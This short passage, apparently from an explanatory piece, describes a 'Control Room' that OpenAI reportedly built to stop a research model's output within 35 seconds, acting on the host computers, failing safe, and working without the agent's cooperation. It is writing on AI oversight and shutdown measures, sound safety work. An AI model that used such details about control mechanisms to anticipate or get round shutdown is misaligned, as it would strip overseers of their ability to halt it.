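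For research, OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, the output of the most advanced research models also stops. Neither kind of stop requires the agent to cooperate.
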